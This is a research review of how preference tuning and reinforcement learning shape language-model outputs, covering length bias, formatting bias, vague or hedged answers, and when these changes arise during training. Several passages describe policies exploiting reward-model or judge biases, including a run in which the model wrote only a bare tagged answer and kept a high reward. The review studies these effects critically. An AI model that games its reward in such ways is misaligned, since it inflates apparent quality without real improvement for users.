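Balancing worked much better on Stack. The reward model kept 62% accuracy with almost no correlation with length, and PPO with this model produced answers of 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the SFT model. This PPO model's answers won 57% of comparisons with those from standard PPO. Preference fine-tuning can therefore improve measured quality while making answers shorter.

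On RLCD, the correlation was still 0.62 after balancing, so the imbalance between longer and shorter winners can't be its only cause. The reward model may favour length itself, or it may have learned to give high scores to some other feature that longer replies share.

The mismatched pairs address length bias indirectly, by giving the reward model extra training in relevance. In each pair, a rejected answer to the question is labeled as better than an answer to a different question. These pairs reduced the correlation between length and reward on all three datasets without reducing accuracy. PPO still produced longer answers than the SFT model, and on RLCD its answers averaged 112 tokens, longer than with the standard reward model.

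Singhal and colleagues also trained a reward model on judgements of harmlessness. Its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with response length, and PPO did not lengthen the answers. Refusals are short and often harmless, so brevity is the useful cue in this data. Whether a reward model scores long answers higher evidently depends on its training data, though it may still exaggerate whichever length cue the data contain.

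In the same study's confidence analysis, the reward models' confident predictions usually favoured the longer answer, whether they were right or wrong. This pattern was strongest on WebGPT, which also had the smallest non-length gain. Confident predictions were rare because the two answers in most pairs received similar scores.

The researchers suspected that reward models were learning the length rule from a few easy pairs, so they trained new models on roughly half the data, keeping the pairs with low confidence. On Stack, the correlation with length fell from 0.55 to 0.31 and accuracy fell from 70% to 59.5%. On WebGPT, the correlation barely changed, from 0.72 to 0.67, so the length rule there doesn't depend on a few easy pairs.

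None of this shows that reward models learn length early, because the confidence analysis leaves out the first epoch. The analysis covers five epochs of training, but the reward models used for PPO usually trained for only one or two, so most of it concerns epochs after those models had stopped training.

### Length bias in later reward models

Later reward models still show the bias. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports results for reward models trained from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues (HH). The 7-billion-parameter version chose the preferred response in 80% of test pairs where that response was longer and 59% where it was shorter. The 1.5-billion-parameter version had almost the same figures, so a larger model didn't reduce the bias in this size range.

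These numbers also show that the reward models learned more than length, since a rule that always chose the longer answer would score 100% on the first group and 0% on the other. Not every difference between the two groups is a mistake by the reward models. If annotators often choose the longer of two equally good answers, a model that predicts their choices well has to do the same.

To reduce the bias, Zhao and colleagues trained a small network to predict the reward from length alone and retrained the reward model so that its scores no longer correlated with those predictions, alternating between the two networks every eight steps. Accuracy fell to 71% where the preferred answer was longer and rose to 67% where it was shorter. Overall accuracy dropped from 70.8% to 69%, partly because the preferred answer is longer in 58% of the test pairs. They report that using the corrected model to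 choose among eight answers or to label pairs for DPO gave better length-controlled win rates, which adjust for a judge's preference for long answers.

*ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024) describes how the developers of ChatGLM, a deployed chat service from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, dealt with the same problem. They collected about 222,000 comparisons, grouped the pairs by the difference in length between the two answers, and balanced each group so that longer and shorter answers won equally often. They report that this did not entirely eliminate the reward model's biases.

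One reason may be that a reward model depends more on length when it scores unfamiliar text. Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, trained a reward model on a length-balanced dataset of answers that came from models other than their own. On held-out pairs from the dataset it worked fairly well, including on most pairs where the shorter answer was better. They then tested it on answers from the SFT model that they planned to train:

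| Task | Dataset pairs: longer answer better | Dataset pairs: shorter answer better | SFT model's pairs: longer answer better | SFT model's pairs: shorter answer better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 78% | 59% | 72% | 34% |
| Translation | 90% | 78% | 72% | 37% |
| Chat | 78% | 69% | 65% | 44% |
| Creative or other text generation | 77% | 78% | 65% | 62% |

When the shorter answer was better, the reward model's accuracy on the SFT model's own answers fell below 50% for seven of the ten task types. The reward model had learned something other than length, but much of it did not transfer to the text it would score during PPO. Balancing a dataset therefore doesn't guarantee balanced rewards once the policy writes its own answers.

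These results date from 2024 and 2025 and come mostly from modest-sized models. They show that ordinary reward-model training still produces a length bias, but they are only weak evidence about the reward models used to train the leading systems of 2026.

### When length changes during PPO and DPO

Kutalev and Markoff provide some direct evidence on timing. They plotted average answer length and average reward-model score throughout a PPO run. At first the two rose together. Later the score kept rising because of other changes in the model, which Kutalev and Markoff did not identify.

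The run shows that length contributed to the reward gain early on, but it doesn't establish that the later changes were improvements in substance, which is how the popular explanation would describe them. During training, Kutalev and Markoff tracked several benchmarks, including tests of arithmetic and general knowledge, so that they could stop if performance fell. The scores stayed level or declined slightly. In direct comparisons with the SFT model, the final policy was better at some types of task and worse at others.

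Singhal and colleagues found that DPO also lengthened answers on all three of their datasets, from 100 tokens to 164 on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. These increases were smaller than those under PPO. The comparison covers only the start and end of training.

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on the HH dialogues for two epochs. They used GPT-4 to compare answers from intermediate checkpoints with the preferred answers in the dataset. Within the first tenth of an epoch, the answers became almost twice as long as the SFT model's, and the win rate peaked. Length and KL divergence continued to rise after that, but the win rate did not.

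Length clearly changes early in this run. But the win rate had also risen by then, so the curves show length changing before quality only if the early gain came mainly from GPT-4's preference for long answers. Park and colleagues think it probably did. They suggest that standard DPO quickly exploits the judge's bias and then fails to learn more complex features of the preferences.

They tested this idea by adding a length term to the loss. Let $m_\theta$ be the ordinary DPO margin, the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss. The new loss is

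$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(m_\theta + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)\Big]$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. When the winner is longer, the added term already accounts for part of the preference, so the policy has less to learn from that pair. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a pair whose winner is 50 tokens shorter has about 1.65 times the weight, at the first update, of one whose winner is 50 tokens longer.

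With this correction, the answers hardly became longer and the win rate rose steadily through both epochs. The final policy had a higher win rate than the standard one, with answers almost half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence. GPT-4's preference for length would have worked against this policy, so the improvement probably reflects something other than length.

This is the best evidence so far that DPO learns length faster than it learns other things a judge values, but it isn't conclusive. The correction changes how much each pair counts and keeps the policy closer to its starting point, so it may have slowed the learning of every feature, not just quality. The result also comes from one small model and one dataset. With 256 answers per checkpoint, the 90% interval around a win rate near 50% is about five points either way.

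The fixed training data can't easily explain why DPO nearly doubled the length of the policy's answers, since preferred answers in the HH data average 80 tokens and rejected ones 76. Park and colleagues examined the implicit reward, $\beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, which DPO learns in place of a separate reward model. This reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the dataset, but length explained 30–46% of its variance on answers the policy had written. They conclude that length bias appears mainly outside the training distribution, as it did for Kutalev and Markoff's reward model.

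Part of that correlation may arise because the implicit reward is a sum of one log-ratio per token. For text the policy writes itself, the expected log-ratio at each token is a KL divergence, which can't be negative, so longer answers tend to have larger totals. A policy with no preference for length could therefore show some correlation on its own answers. This does not explain why the answers grew, but it makes the 30–46% an uncertain measure of how much the policy had learned to favor length.

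### Whether longer answers contain more information

Longer answers may win because they are more informative. Non-length reward gain can't test this explanation, because it compares only answers of similar length. If an answer becomes longer by including a useful example, the method attributes the extra reward to length.

A better test is to shorten the answers and see whether quality falls. Singhal and colleagues tried several changes to PPO that limited length. On WebGPT, rescaling the rewards during training cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128, and the shorter answers still won 49% of comparisons with those from standard PPO. The extra hundred tokens made no detectable difference, even though the judge may favour length. On RLCD, the same change cut the average from 94 tokens to 82, and the win rate was only 41%. Some of the added length on RLCD may have been useful, although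 the judge's bias or a less successful training run could also explain the lower win rate.

Park and colleagues compared length-corrected policies with standard DPO policies whose answers had about the same average length because a stronger KL penalty had kept them short. The corrected policies won more often, by close to 20% on the dialogue data and 15% on summaries of Reddit posts. DPO can thus improve answers considerably without lengthening them.

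*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) presents a proof that DPO's optimisation is sensitive to length and proposes a modified version of the algorithm. This version produced answers 10–40% shorter than those from existing methods and performed better, especially in reasoning. This suggests that the missing text contained little useful information.

The reward-model results support the same conclusion. When Zhao and colleagues removed the correlation with length, their larger model's accuracy rose from 58.7% to 67.4% on pairs where the shorter answer had won. The model had evidence that those answers were better, but length had often outweighed it.

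Their fitted curve is consistent with a weaker form of the objection. Reward rose almost in proportion to length for short answers and more slowly for medium ones, but showed no stable pattern for long ones. We would expect this if very short answers often omit something important and long ones seldom do. But the curve uses only token counts, so it can't show whether missing information is the cause.

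The objection therefore holds for some of the added length, particularly in short answers. It can't explain why answers more than doubled in length on WebGPT and nearly doubled in the HH dialogues, since shorter answers did as well or better in both. To measure how much information the extra words contain, a study would have to examine them directly, for instance by counting the correct and relevant claims at each checkpoint.

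### The order in which models learn preference pairs

Researchers can also identify which preference pairs a model learns first and check whether length is what they have in common. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, followed 300 held-out pairs through DPO training. They counted a pair as learned from the step at which the winner's implicit reward exceeded the loser's by more than 0.4 and the gap stayed above 0.4. They did this in 40 runs, using four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters and ten subsets of the training data for each.

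The order was very similar from run to run. The pairs were held out, so the sequence of the training data can't have determined this order directly. The similarity across models suggests that the order depends on the pairs themselves, or on representations that different models acquire in pretraining.

Measuring the implicit reward after every update takes a lot of compute, so for larger samples Gao and colleagues used validation loss, the DPO loss on a pair that the model hadn't trained on. Average validation loss correlated with the average learning step at about 0.93. To test whether DPO first learns that longer answers win, they divided pairs into easy, medium and difficult groups by validation loss and compared answer lengths. Such learning should make winners much longer than losers in the easy group, but they were not. Neither the winner's length nor the difference in length varied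 significantly between the groups, and the difficult pairs, if anything, had longer answers.

This conflicts with the confidence analysis, in which the preferred response was longer in most of the easy pairs. Differences between the studies could explain the conflict. Singhal and colleagues examined separate reward models on pairs from the models' training data, after the first epoch. Gao and colleagues examined DPO on held-out pairs and usually trained for one epoch, the period that the other analysis omits. The studies also used different datasets. The DPO result is closer to a measurement of learning order, and it doesn't support a rule that models learn length first.

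The order in which a model learns pairs doesn't establish the order in which it learns features, since it may learn one pair through length and another through relevance. The fixed threshold may also make pairs of long answers look easier to learn than they are. If the runs used the paper's usual $\beta$ of 0.01, a gap of 0.4 requires the relative log-probability of the two answers to change by 40 nats, and a long answer has more tokens over which that change can build up. This could hide a real difficulty in learning from long answers.

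In a smaller dataset, Gao and colleagues looked at three of the easiest pairs, three of the most difficult, and three near the point where further training began to do harm. In the easiest pairs, the preferred reply was short and plain, while the rejected one rambled in a childish voice, full of giggling and bouncing. The intermediate pairs included requests to add two large numbers and to translate from Japanese into Filipino. The most difficult included pairs that seemed to be mislabeled, with a long or childish reply preferred over a short, sensible one.

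These nine examples suggest a different version of the surface-first explanation, though they are too few to establish a general order. The model could distinguish the answers in the easiest pairs by tone alone, while some of the intermediate pairs required arithmetic or knowledge of a language. The model may well learn a simple cue first, but in these pairs that cue favoured the shorter answer.

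Training only on easy pairs had mixed results. Gao and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on the easier half of a larger dataset. Its length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 27%, compared with 15% after DPO on all the pairs. But its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 41% before preference fine-tuning to 14%, whereas DPO on all the pairs left it at 30%. The researchers attribute part of the fall to correct answers in the wrong format, and part to the removal of difficult pairs, which included much of the mathematics. They also note that the method tends to favour longer responses, even though the winning answers in the easy pairs were not significantly longer. A policy can evidently become more verbose without first learning from pairs in which the longer answer wins.

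## Formatting before content, in preference tuning and in reinforcement learning on mathematics

Formatting, like length, can improve an answer or only make it look better. In preference fine-tuning, researchers have measured how strongly judges favour formatting, but have rarely measured when formatting increases during training. Evidence on timing is better for reinforcement learning on mathematics, where the reward usually requires a particular format.

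### Which judges favour formatting

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested how judges respond to bold text, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and affirmative openings such as "Sure". For each feature, they took 200 answers that contained it, made a copy of each without it, and had the judges compare the two versions. A judge that ignores formatting should choose the formatted version about half the time. The table shows the percentage of times each judge chose the formatted version, with ties counted as half.

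| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90 | 76 | 87 | 81 | 87 | 89 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99 | 89 | 97 | 78 | 75 | 85 |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3 | 97 | 94 | 71 | 64 | 85 | 48 |
| FsfairX | 96 | 69 | 15 | 29 | 65 | 60 |
| ArmoRM | 98 | 51 | 55 | 35 | 27 | 29 |
| OffsetBias | 78 | 84 | 28 | 38 | 62 | 31 |

Six of the seven judges preferred bold text. The exception was a DPO-trained model scored by its implicit reward. The other six agreed on little else. FsfairX usually preferred responses without emojis, and ArmoRM, which scores several qualities separately, was almost neutral about lists. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX retrained to remove other biases, had a stronger preference for lists than the original. So reward models do not favor formatting in general, and each one's preferences depend partly on its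 training data.

The evidence about human judges is weaker, because it comes from existing datasets rather than edited pairs. In about 50,000 conversations in which users chose between two chatbots, the winning answers more often contained bold text, lists, exclamation marks and affirmative openings. Users did not share GPT-4's preference for emojis and links. These correlations don't show that users chose an answer because of its lists, since better models may also use more lists.

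Formatting could outweigh content when GPT-4 judged answers. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 compared two correct calculations of the shadow cast by a 60-metre building and preferred the second, which was slightly more rigorous. When the researchers added bold formatting to the first answer and changed nothing else, GPT-4 preferred the first.

### How little data creates the bias

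Zhang and colleagues also measured how many biased examples a reward model needs to acquire such a preference. They started with UltraFeedback, a preference dataset labeled by GPT-4, and removed the pairs that contained the feature under test. They then added a small number of pairs in which the winner had the feature and the loser was the same answer without it. The reward models, trained from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, chose the formatted version of the test answers at these rates:

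| Biased pairs added | Bold | List |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 88% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

The original dataset had 71,600 pairs, so 0.14% of it is at most about 100 pairs. That was enough to make a neutral reward model choose lists more than 70% of the time. A large effect for bold text took about five times as many pairs.

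This is strong evidence that a reward model learns formatting easily, but not that it learns formatting more easily than substance. The two answers in each added pair differ only in formatting, so the reward model can fit the label only by scoring the formatting. Ordinary pairs differ in many ways at once. A fair comparison, which Zhang and colleagues did not run, would add 100 pairs that are identical except for a factual error and test whether the reward model then detected errors in other answers.

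They did show that a reward model can be trained not to favor formatting. Deleting every response with bold text or lists removed 57% of the pairs and made the reward model less accurate. They got better results by training the reward model to score quality and formatting separately, with a penalty when the quality score correlated with the number of bold words or list items. This reduced the preference for bold text from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%. On test pairs that could not be decided by formatting, accuracy stayed about the same for chat and rose from 85% to 90% for reasoning. The data therefore contained enough information about quality, as it did when Zhao and colleagues removed length bias.

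### From the reward model to the policy

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. Zhang and colleagues tried this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a reward model biased towards bold text and lists. As the number of candidates grew, the share of chosen answers with bold text rose from 43% to 52%, and the share with lists rose from 57% to 64%. Best-of-n sampling doesn't train the model that writes the answers, so the increase came entirely from existing variation among its answers.

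The main training experiments used an SFT model with much less formatting. Offline DPO used 60,000 prompts at once, with answers generated by the SFT model. Iterative DPO used the same number of prompts in three rounds of 20,000, and in each round the current policy generated new answers for the reward model to compare. The table gives, in per cent, the share of answers with each feature, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval (a set of 805 test prompts), and scores on two mathematics benchmarks.

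| Model | Bold | Lists | Win rate | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.4 | 27.0 | 10.2 | 76.9 | 30.0 |
| Offline DPO | 4.2 | 44.8 | 21.4 | 79.4 | 31.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9 | 55.6 | 33.1 | 80.5 | 30.7 |
| PPO | 22.7 | 46.9 | 28.8 | 73.6 | 30.6 |

The researchers had biased this reward model on purpose, so the size of the increases is weak evidence about ordinary training. But formatting also grew without deliberate bias. Another group had applied iterative DPO to the same SFT model, using a reward model trained on more data, and 42% of the resulting model's answers contained bold text and 49% contained lists.

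The rounds of iterative DPO give some evidence on timing. After the first round, the policy had about as much formatting as the offline DPO model. If the offline model's figures for each feature are a fair substitute for the policy's, lists had made about 62% of their eventual increase by then, and bold text about 14%. The win rate had made 46% of its eventual gain, reaching 20.7%. Lists therefore increased slightly earlier than the win rate and bold text much later, which doesn't fit a simple rule that formatting comes first.

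Starting frequency explains much of the difference between lists and bold text. Only 0.4% of the SFT model's answers contained bold text, so its variance was about a fiftieth of that for lists, and the covariance argument predicts a slow start. The odds of bold text rose about twelvefold in the first round and eightfold over the next two. The reward was therefore increasing the use of bold text from the beginning, but bold text was still too rare for its percentage to rise much.

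The comparison with the win rate is less informative, because AlpacaEval's judge, GPT-4, is biased towards bold text and lists, and length control doesn't correct for that. The mathematics scores are a better measure of substance, but Zhang and colleagues report them only for the SFT model and the finished models. A search found no preference-tuning study that measured formatting and correctness at the same checkpoints, so it is unknown whether formatting or correctness changes first in this kind of training.

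Preference tuning doesn't always add formatting, or improve it. According to *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), the base version of Llama 3.1 8B used 0.49 em dashes per thousand words and the tuned version used none, while GPT-4.1 used 10.6. The paper attributes the difference to RLHF, but a comparison of base and tuned models also includes the effects of SFT. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes a 300-billion-parameter model that had trouble structuring its answers and following formatting instructions during DPO. Its developers repaired this with another DPO phase, computing the loss only on the parts of each answer that concerned format. Following formatting instructions is evidently a different skill from adding lists by habit, and the model had not learned it well enough from the earlier DPO.

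### What preference optimisation changes inside a model

Researchers can also estimate the importance of formatting by looking at a model's internal features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature is labelled by the text that activates it. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues, 2025) used these features to control what preference optimisation could change.

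Researchers froze Google's Gemma-2-2B-it and Gemma-2-9B-it and trained a small adapter that could strengthen or weaken features at one layer. They trained it on UltraFeedback pairs with the SimPO loss, which is related to DPO but compares average log-probabilities per token and needs no reference model. An AI classifier then identified style features, such as those for lists and punctuation, and alignment features, such as those for honesty and safety.

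In the unmodified 2B model, 19% of active features were style features and 23% were alignment features. The adapter raised the first proportion by 155% and lowered the second by 44%. The changes in the 9B model were larger still. To find out which changes mattered, Ferrao and colleagues switched off the adapter's effect on one category at a time and measured the loss:

| | 2B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|
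| Loss without the adapter | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| Loss with the full adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Alignment features switched off | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Style features switched off | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Both switched off | 5.45 | 4.10 |

Switching off the style features removed 58% of the improvement in the 2B model and 21% in the 9B model, while switching off alignment features removed 1% and 6%. Ferrao and colleagues conclude that the adapter used style as a proxy for quality.

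These numbers don't fully support that conclusion. With both categories of features switched off, the 2B model kept about a third of its improvement and the 9B model kept more than half. A feature for multiplication or geography would belong to neither category, so the adapter may have used content even though alignment features contributed little.

Ferrao and colleagues also trained new adapters that could not use style features. The loss fell to 3.90 in the 2B model and 2.62 in the 9B model. These reductions were 70% and 96% of those achieved with the full adapter. The larger model could therefore learn the preferences almost as well without style features, even though the original adapter had relied on them. TruthfulQA scores rose from 56% to 60% in the 2B model and by less than a point in the 9B model.

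The adapters also damaged the models. The 9B model's length-controlled win rate fell from 35% to 0.2% and its GSM8K score fell from 76% to zero, whereas full fine-tuning with SimPO left its GSM8K score at 78%. The adapted models learned to rank answers in the dataset but could no longer write good ones, so the adapters may have used style features in ways that ordinary preference tuning does not. All the measurements come from finished adapters, so they are evidence about which features the adapters used, but not about when they learned them.

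### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

The clearest timing evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the final answer is correct. This training uses no annotators, preference pairs or learned reward model, so the results can't show how models respond to human judgements. They do make it much easier to separate format from correctness.

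Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, followed Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, through 600 steps of training on mathematics problems. They mostly analysed group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to a problem and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. An answer received a reward of 1 if it was correct and inside an answer tag or a box, and 0 otherwise.

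Du and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 50 steps, 13 in all including the starting model. Sparse autoencoders trained on different checkpoints normally have different features, which makes the checkpoints hard to compare. The researchers therefore trained a single autoencoder on activations from all the checkpoints, a method they call Fixed-SAE Track. This let them follow each feature's average activation through the whole run.

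They also graded answers in two ways. Strict accuracy, like the reward, requires a correct answer in a valid wrapper, while lenient accuracy requires only a correct answer. The tag rate is the share of answers with a valid wrapper, whether or not the answer is correct.

| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Tag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| After the 600-step run | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

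Strict accuracy more than tripled, but the change in lenient accuracy is well within sampling error. The model already reached many of the right answers and was learning to put them where the grader would detect them. Consistent with this, the features that grew most respond to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks, the start of a new step and the markers around mathematical notation. Features for the people, objects and units in a problem became weaker.

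About 86% of the total growth in features occurred before step 50, mostly in formatting features. Du and colleagues report that features related to reasoning changed later. But step 50 is the first checkpoint after the start, so the order of changes within those first 50 steps is unknown. The autoencoder also leaves about half of the variance in the activations unexplained, and they report lenient accuracies only for the start and end of training. The claim that reasoning improved later therefore rests mainly on how they interpret the features.

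The wrapper probably spreads quickly because it is the same for every problem. An update that makes the tag more likely on one problem also makes it more likely on others, but different problems seldom have the same answer. Training on GSM8K, for instance, raised strict accuracy on the harder MATH-500 problems by 13 percentage points and lenient accuracy by only 3. A lookup table with separate probabilities for every prompt could not transfer formatting between problems, so the early rise in formatting depends on how a network shares what it learns across prompts.

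The reward explicitly requires the wrapper, though, so it isn't a surface heuristic in the usual sense. Paragraph breaks and step markers are closer to one, since an answer can earn full reward without them. Du and colleagues also took the untrained model and strengthened the features that training had amplified. The tag rate rose to 0.600 and strict accuracy to 0.192, about the same as after training. Lenient accuracy rose to 0.333, but this increase was again within sampling error.

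Much of the improvement in correctness from training may also draw on abilities the model already had. The researchers found 29 problems that a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, got wrong before training and right afterwards. When they sampled 64 answers to each problem from the model as it was before training, it solved all 29 at least once.

### The decaying learning rate

Du and colleagues identify a confound in their own timing result. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, followed a cosine schedule that shrinks it towards the end of a run:

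$$\eta(t) = \frac{\eta_0}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

Here $\eta_0$ is the starting learning rate, $t$ is the step and $T$ is the length of the run. The model stopped improving early because the updates had become small, so anything it would have learned later had less chance to appear.

If the learning rate schedule covered all 600 steps and had no warm-up, the rate was still at 98% of its starting value at step 50, but had fallen to 50% at step 300 and 7% at step 500. The first 50 steps account for about 17% of the sum of the learning rates, and the last 300 for about 18%. If features changed in proportion to the learning rate, about 17% of their growth would have come before step 50. The observed figure is 86%, so the schedule alone can't explain the early growth in formatting. It could explain why reasoning improved so little afterwards.

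The researchers therefore continued training for 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate. Lenient accuracy rose from 0.300 to 0.408, strict accuracy from 0.050 to 0.408, and the tag rate from 0.108 to 0.983. They say this run started from the plateau, but its starting figures are close to those of the untrained model, and the short run had already reached a tag rate of 0.533. The gains may therefore be measured from the beginning of training.

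By the end, almost every answer had a wrapper, so only better answers could raise the reward. Correctness apparently improved, with a measured gain of 11 percentage points, but the size of the gain is uncertain. The confidence intervals for the short run imply a test of 120 problems. If the longer run used the same number and the two results are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 6 percentage points.

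A surface habit can also appear after long training. In another, heavily trained run, the model learned to write only a tagged answer to the training problems, which cut its average response to them from 205 tokens to 9. Its reward stayed high. On new problems, it still wrote solutions of normal length.

### Separate rewards for format and accuracy

Some training runs reward format and accuracy separately, so each has its own reward curve. In *GHPO*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics with standard GRPO and with a modified version that adds part of the solution to the prompt when every sampled answer is wrong. A correct answer earned 2 points, and using the required reasoning and answer tags earned 1, whether or not the answer was correct.

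Under both methods, the format reward came close to its maximum early in training and stayed there. Accuracy was consistently higher with the modified method, so it still depended on the training method after the model had learned the format. Liu and colleagues had expected the model to need some time to learn the format, so they used ordinary GRPO for the first 20 steps. Otherwise, badly formatted answers would have made most problems look too difficult.

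With an explicit reward for format, this result is unsurprising. GRPO also gives format a further advantage through the way it compares answers. It converts each reward $R_i$ into

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{sd}(R)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover all the answers to one problem. Suppose that eight answers are all wrong and four of them have the right format. The formatted answers then have a value of +1 and the others −1, so the update teaches format alone, and the division by the standard deviation gives it full strength. In Liu and colleagues' training, about 60% of problems were still too hard for the model in later stages. On those problems standard GRPO could teach the model format but not correctness.

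The learning rate decayed to zero here too, after a warm-up over the first tenth of training, so later gains in accuracy may again be understated. Answer length rose steadily under both methods, perhaps because the answers contained more reasoning, and didn't jump early as format had.

The changes that reinforcement learning makes inside a model don't always finish early. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained copies of the same base models on identical data with SFT and with reinforcement learning. SFT quickly introduced many specialised features, which then stabilised, while the changes under reinforcement learning were smaller and continued throughout training. In Du and colleagues' run, too, the set of active features kept changing smoothly to the end, although most of the growth in activation had come by step 50. How early training appears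 to finish therefore depends partly on whether researchers measure how strongly features are active or which ones are active.

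## Hedging, vagueness and confidence

People complain both that tuned language models hedge too much and that they sound too sure. These complaints conflict less than they seem to, because "hedging" covers at least four kinds of answer. Suppose a user asks whether cooked rice is safe to eat after being left on the counter overnight.

| Kind of hedging | Example |
|---|---|
| Stated uncertainty | "I'm not sure, but I think you should throw it away." |
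| Vague generality | "Food safety depends on many factors, including storage and preparation." |
| Disclaimer | "Throw it away. I'm not a doctor, so please consult a professional." |
| Refusal or evasion | "I can't give advice about food safety." |

Stated uncertainty, unlike vagueness, helps the user judge how far to trust an answer, so it can be part of the substance. A vague reply can sound confident without answering the question. Preference fine-tuning could make a model both vaguer and less likely to express doubt, and the evidence on judges suggests pressure toward both.

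### Vague answers

The main evidence on vagueness comes from Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They tested five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They define vagueness as making many non-specific claims instead of a few specific ones.

To isolate each feature, they had GPT-4o answer 100 queries and rewrite each answer to strengthen the feature. GPT-4o then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The judges compared the two rewrites and never saw the original, so any general effect of rewriting should appear in both. The vagueness queries were questions about natural language processing research, where readers should want detail.

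Four reward models and three general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) judged the pairs. Three people also judged each pair, and their majority vote set the human benchmark. For vagueness, the three were researchers on the study. They knew the subject but could probably tell which answer was deliberately vague, so this benchmark is less independent than the others.

The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs for vagueness and for jargon, about 40% for sycophancy and about 15% for structure. Their disagreement rate averaged 39.4% across the five features. The general-purpose models differed most from people on length and vagueness.

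Reward models can disagree with people often without strongly preferring the feature. They chose the jargon-heavy answer 47.5% of the time, while people chose it 20.9% of the time. Two judges choosing independently at those rates would disagree on about 49% of pairs, so the reward models' choices on jargon had almost no relation to human ones. The reward models did prefer vagueness, choosing the vague answer about 61% of the time.

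In one published example, the question was how researchers have studied the generation of clarification questions. The specific answer discussed language models such as BERT and what fine-tuning them can achieve, while the vague one touched on eight labelled topics, from data to future prospects. People preferred the specific answer, but the preference model preferred the vague one. Eight labelled topics also look like a list, so the model may have favoured the layout or the breadth of coverage rather than the vagueness.

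The training data only partly explain these preferences. All four reward models were trained on the Skywork collection, and Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of its pairs. A response structured as a list had won 65.5% of the time when the other was not, and a response containing jargon had won 54.4% of the time when the other had none. They report no such advantage for vague responses. On the rewritten pairs, the features correlated on average at −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. The reward models may therefore have learned to favour vagueness through something that accompanies it in the data, though the study doesn't establish this.

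To correct this, the researchers had GPT-4o add the feature to the losing response in training pairs where neither response had it. They fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each feature, and included some ordinary pairs when the feature was structure or jargon. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Feature | Change in how often the reward models chose it | Change in disagreement with people |
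|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

The correction clearly worked for vagueness and jargon. For the other three features, the change in disagreement could be noise. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed, so a reward model can evidently learn to score vague answers lower without getting much worse overall. But Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't train any policies, so their results don't show that preference fine-tuning makes answers vaguer.

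### Confident answers

Other studies find that judges penalise stated uncertainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) used a reward model from the OpenAssistant project to score replies of varying confidence to questions about capital cities. Plain statements averaged 4.03, emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's" averaged 0.82, and hedged ones such as "I think it's" averaged −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged replies means the plain reply would beat the hedged one 99.7% of the time.

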